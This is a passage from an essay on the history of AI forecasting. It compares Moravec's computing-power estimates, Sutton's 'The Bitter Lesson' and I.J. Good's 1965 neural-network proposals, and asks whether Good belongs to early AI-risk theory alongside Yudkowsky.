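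He based this on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends as a million-pixel image, ten times a second. From the thickness of the visual cortex he estimated that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each image. That makes 10,000 operations a second on million-pixel images. A PDP-10, a large computer of the time, would have needed 160 seconds for just one, so the brain was ahead by a factor of

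10,000 × 160 = 1,600,000

Moravec acknowledged that a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of every image, so he reduced the factor to about 100,000. He thought advances in electronics could close the gap in a decade.

Moravec compared AI to flight. With enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers learn aerodynamics best after some experience with bad aeroplanes. In the same way, researchers with enough computing power could try crude methods and improve the ones that worked. He also expected the resulting programs to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement", so his view combined raw computing power with recursive self-improvement.

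Moravec also described a trade between money and ingenuity, as Good had. A program in Lisp, a convenient but slow programming language, is easier to write than an efficient one in machine language, but he estimated that it could need 10 to 100 times as many computers to do the same work. Good's factor of 10,000 is much larger, but Good was comparing a careful design with a careless one, whereas Moravec was comparing ways of running the same calculation.

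Moravec's argument didn't depend on artificial neural networks. He discussed how to program his proposed system of connected processors in languages such as Lisp and Algol. Someone could expect computing power to matter a great deal without expecting neural networks to prevail, so the criticisms of Yudkowsky on these two points need separate evidence. Yudkowsky cited Moravec in 2002, so he probably didn't prefer insight out of ignorance of the alternative.

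### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods able to use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress later levels off.

Chess is one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a machine beat the world champion mainly through massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though learning through self-play also contributed a lot. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even less of it.

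The lesson is contested, and Brooks replied to it within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Sutton also leaves some room for design. He says modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't affect what it shows.

By Sutton's standard, Good was right to let a network learn the meanings of words instead of waiting for someone to design a canonical language. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only general methods for discovering things, and Good's learning rule is an attempt at such a method.

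But Sutton also warned against "building in how we think we think", and much of Good's essay does that. Good put little knowledge of the world into his network, but he designed it around a detailed theory of thought, with one dominant assembly at a time, fading subassemblies and a central control. Today's language models lack these parts of his design.

### Was Good a prophet of scaling?

Good thought in 1965 that building an ultraintelligent machine would take more than a big enough neural network. Immediately after his opening sentence about human survival, he wrote that designing the machine would require understanding "more about the human brain or human thought or both". He thought the network would largely take care of semantics, but only if the designer chose its parameters correctly and connected it properly to its senses and limbs.

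Good's comparison of a well-designed machine with a careless one can also support the opposite conclusion, that careful design is worth a great deal of effort because it might reduce the number of components from ten trillion to a billion. He also planned to use an ordinary computer for the more formal operations, so he didn't expect the network to do everything.

Other researchers also favored brain-like machines. In his IBM lecture, Good described Rosenblatt as "one of a large number of people" who thought that AI researchers could learn something useful from the brain. Good chose a fashionable approach and gave unusually detailed reasons for it. He deserves some credit for that, but less than if he had chosen neural networks when everyone else had given up on them.

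Good compared two imaginary machines and guessed that they might be equally capable. He didn't predict a trend, so nobody could use his comparison to predict what a machine ten times larger would do. Modern scaling forecasts estimate how much a system will improve as developers add computing power or data.

Good thought that size could make up for some missing theory and that learning could replace much of the design work. This puts him closer than Yudkowsky to the believers in scale, though Moravec was more clearly one of them.

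### Does Good belong to early AI-risk theory?

Good's essay came 35 years before early AI-risk theory, if that term means the writing of about 2000 to 2014. He still belongs in this section because he already had most of the theory's central concerns, including the intelligence explosion, the risk of extermination and the need for safeguards.

But Good worked in a different setting from Yudkowsky. In a review of past AI forecasts, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in its collection came from three groups, which included the earliest AI scientists and a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Good fits better with the early scientists, while Yudkowsky fits better with the futurists. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, describe most thought before 2000 on human-level AI and its alignment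 with human aims as extremely speculative, a description Good would probably have accepted.

Since the later authors left his neural network behind, he is best described as a forerunner whom they cited for one paragraph. Calling him a full member of the tradition would change some of the verdicts:

| Criticism | If Good is a member | If Good is a forerunner |
|---|---|---|
| Early authors didn't expect neural networks | False as a claim about all of them | Fair about Yudkowsky, who knew of networks but preferred other methods |
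| The feedback argument needs a readable program | False | Still false |
| Early authors expected a small team with a key insight | False as a claim about all of them | Fair about Yudkowsky, but Hanson disagreed at the time |

Who counts as part of the tradition affects the verdicts on what people expected, but not the verdict on the feedback argument, which concerns whether its conclusion follows from its premises. Including Good would make the tradition look more far-sighted than its later writers were, and judging everyone by Yudkowsky would hide his disagreement with Hanson.
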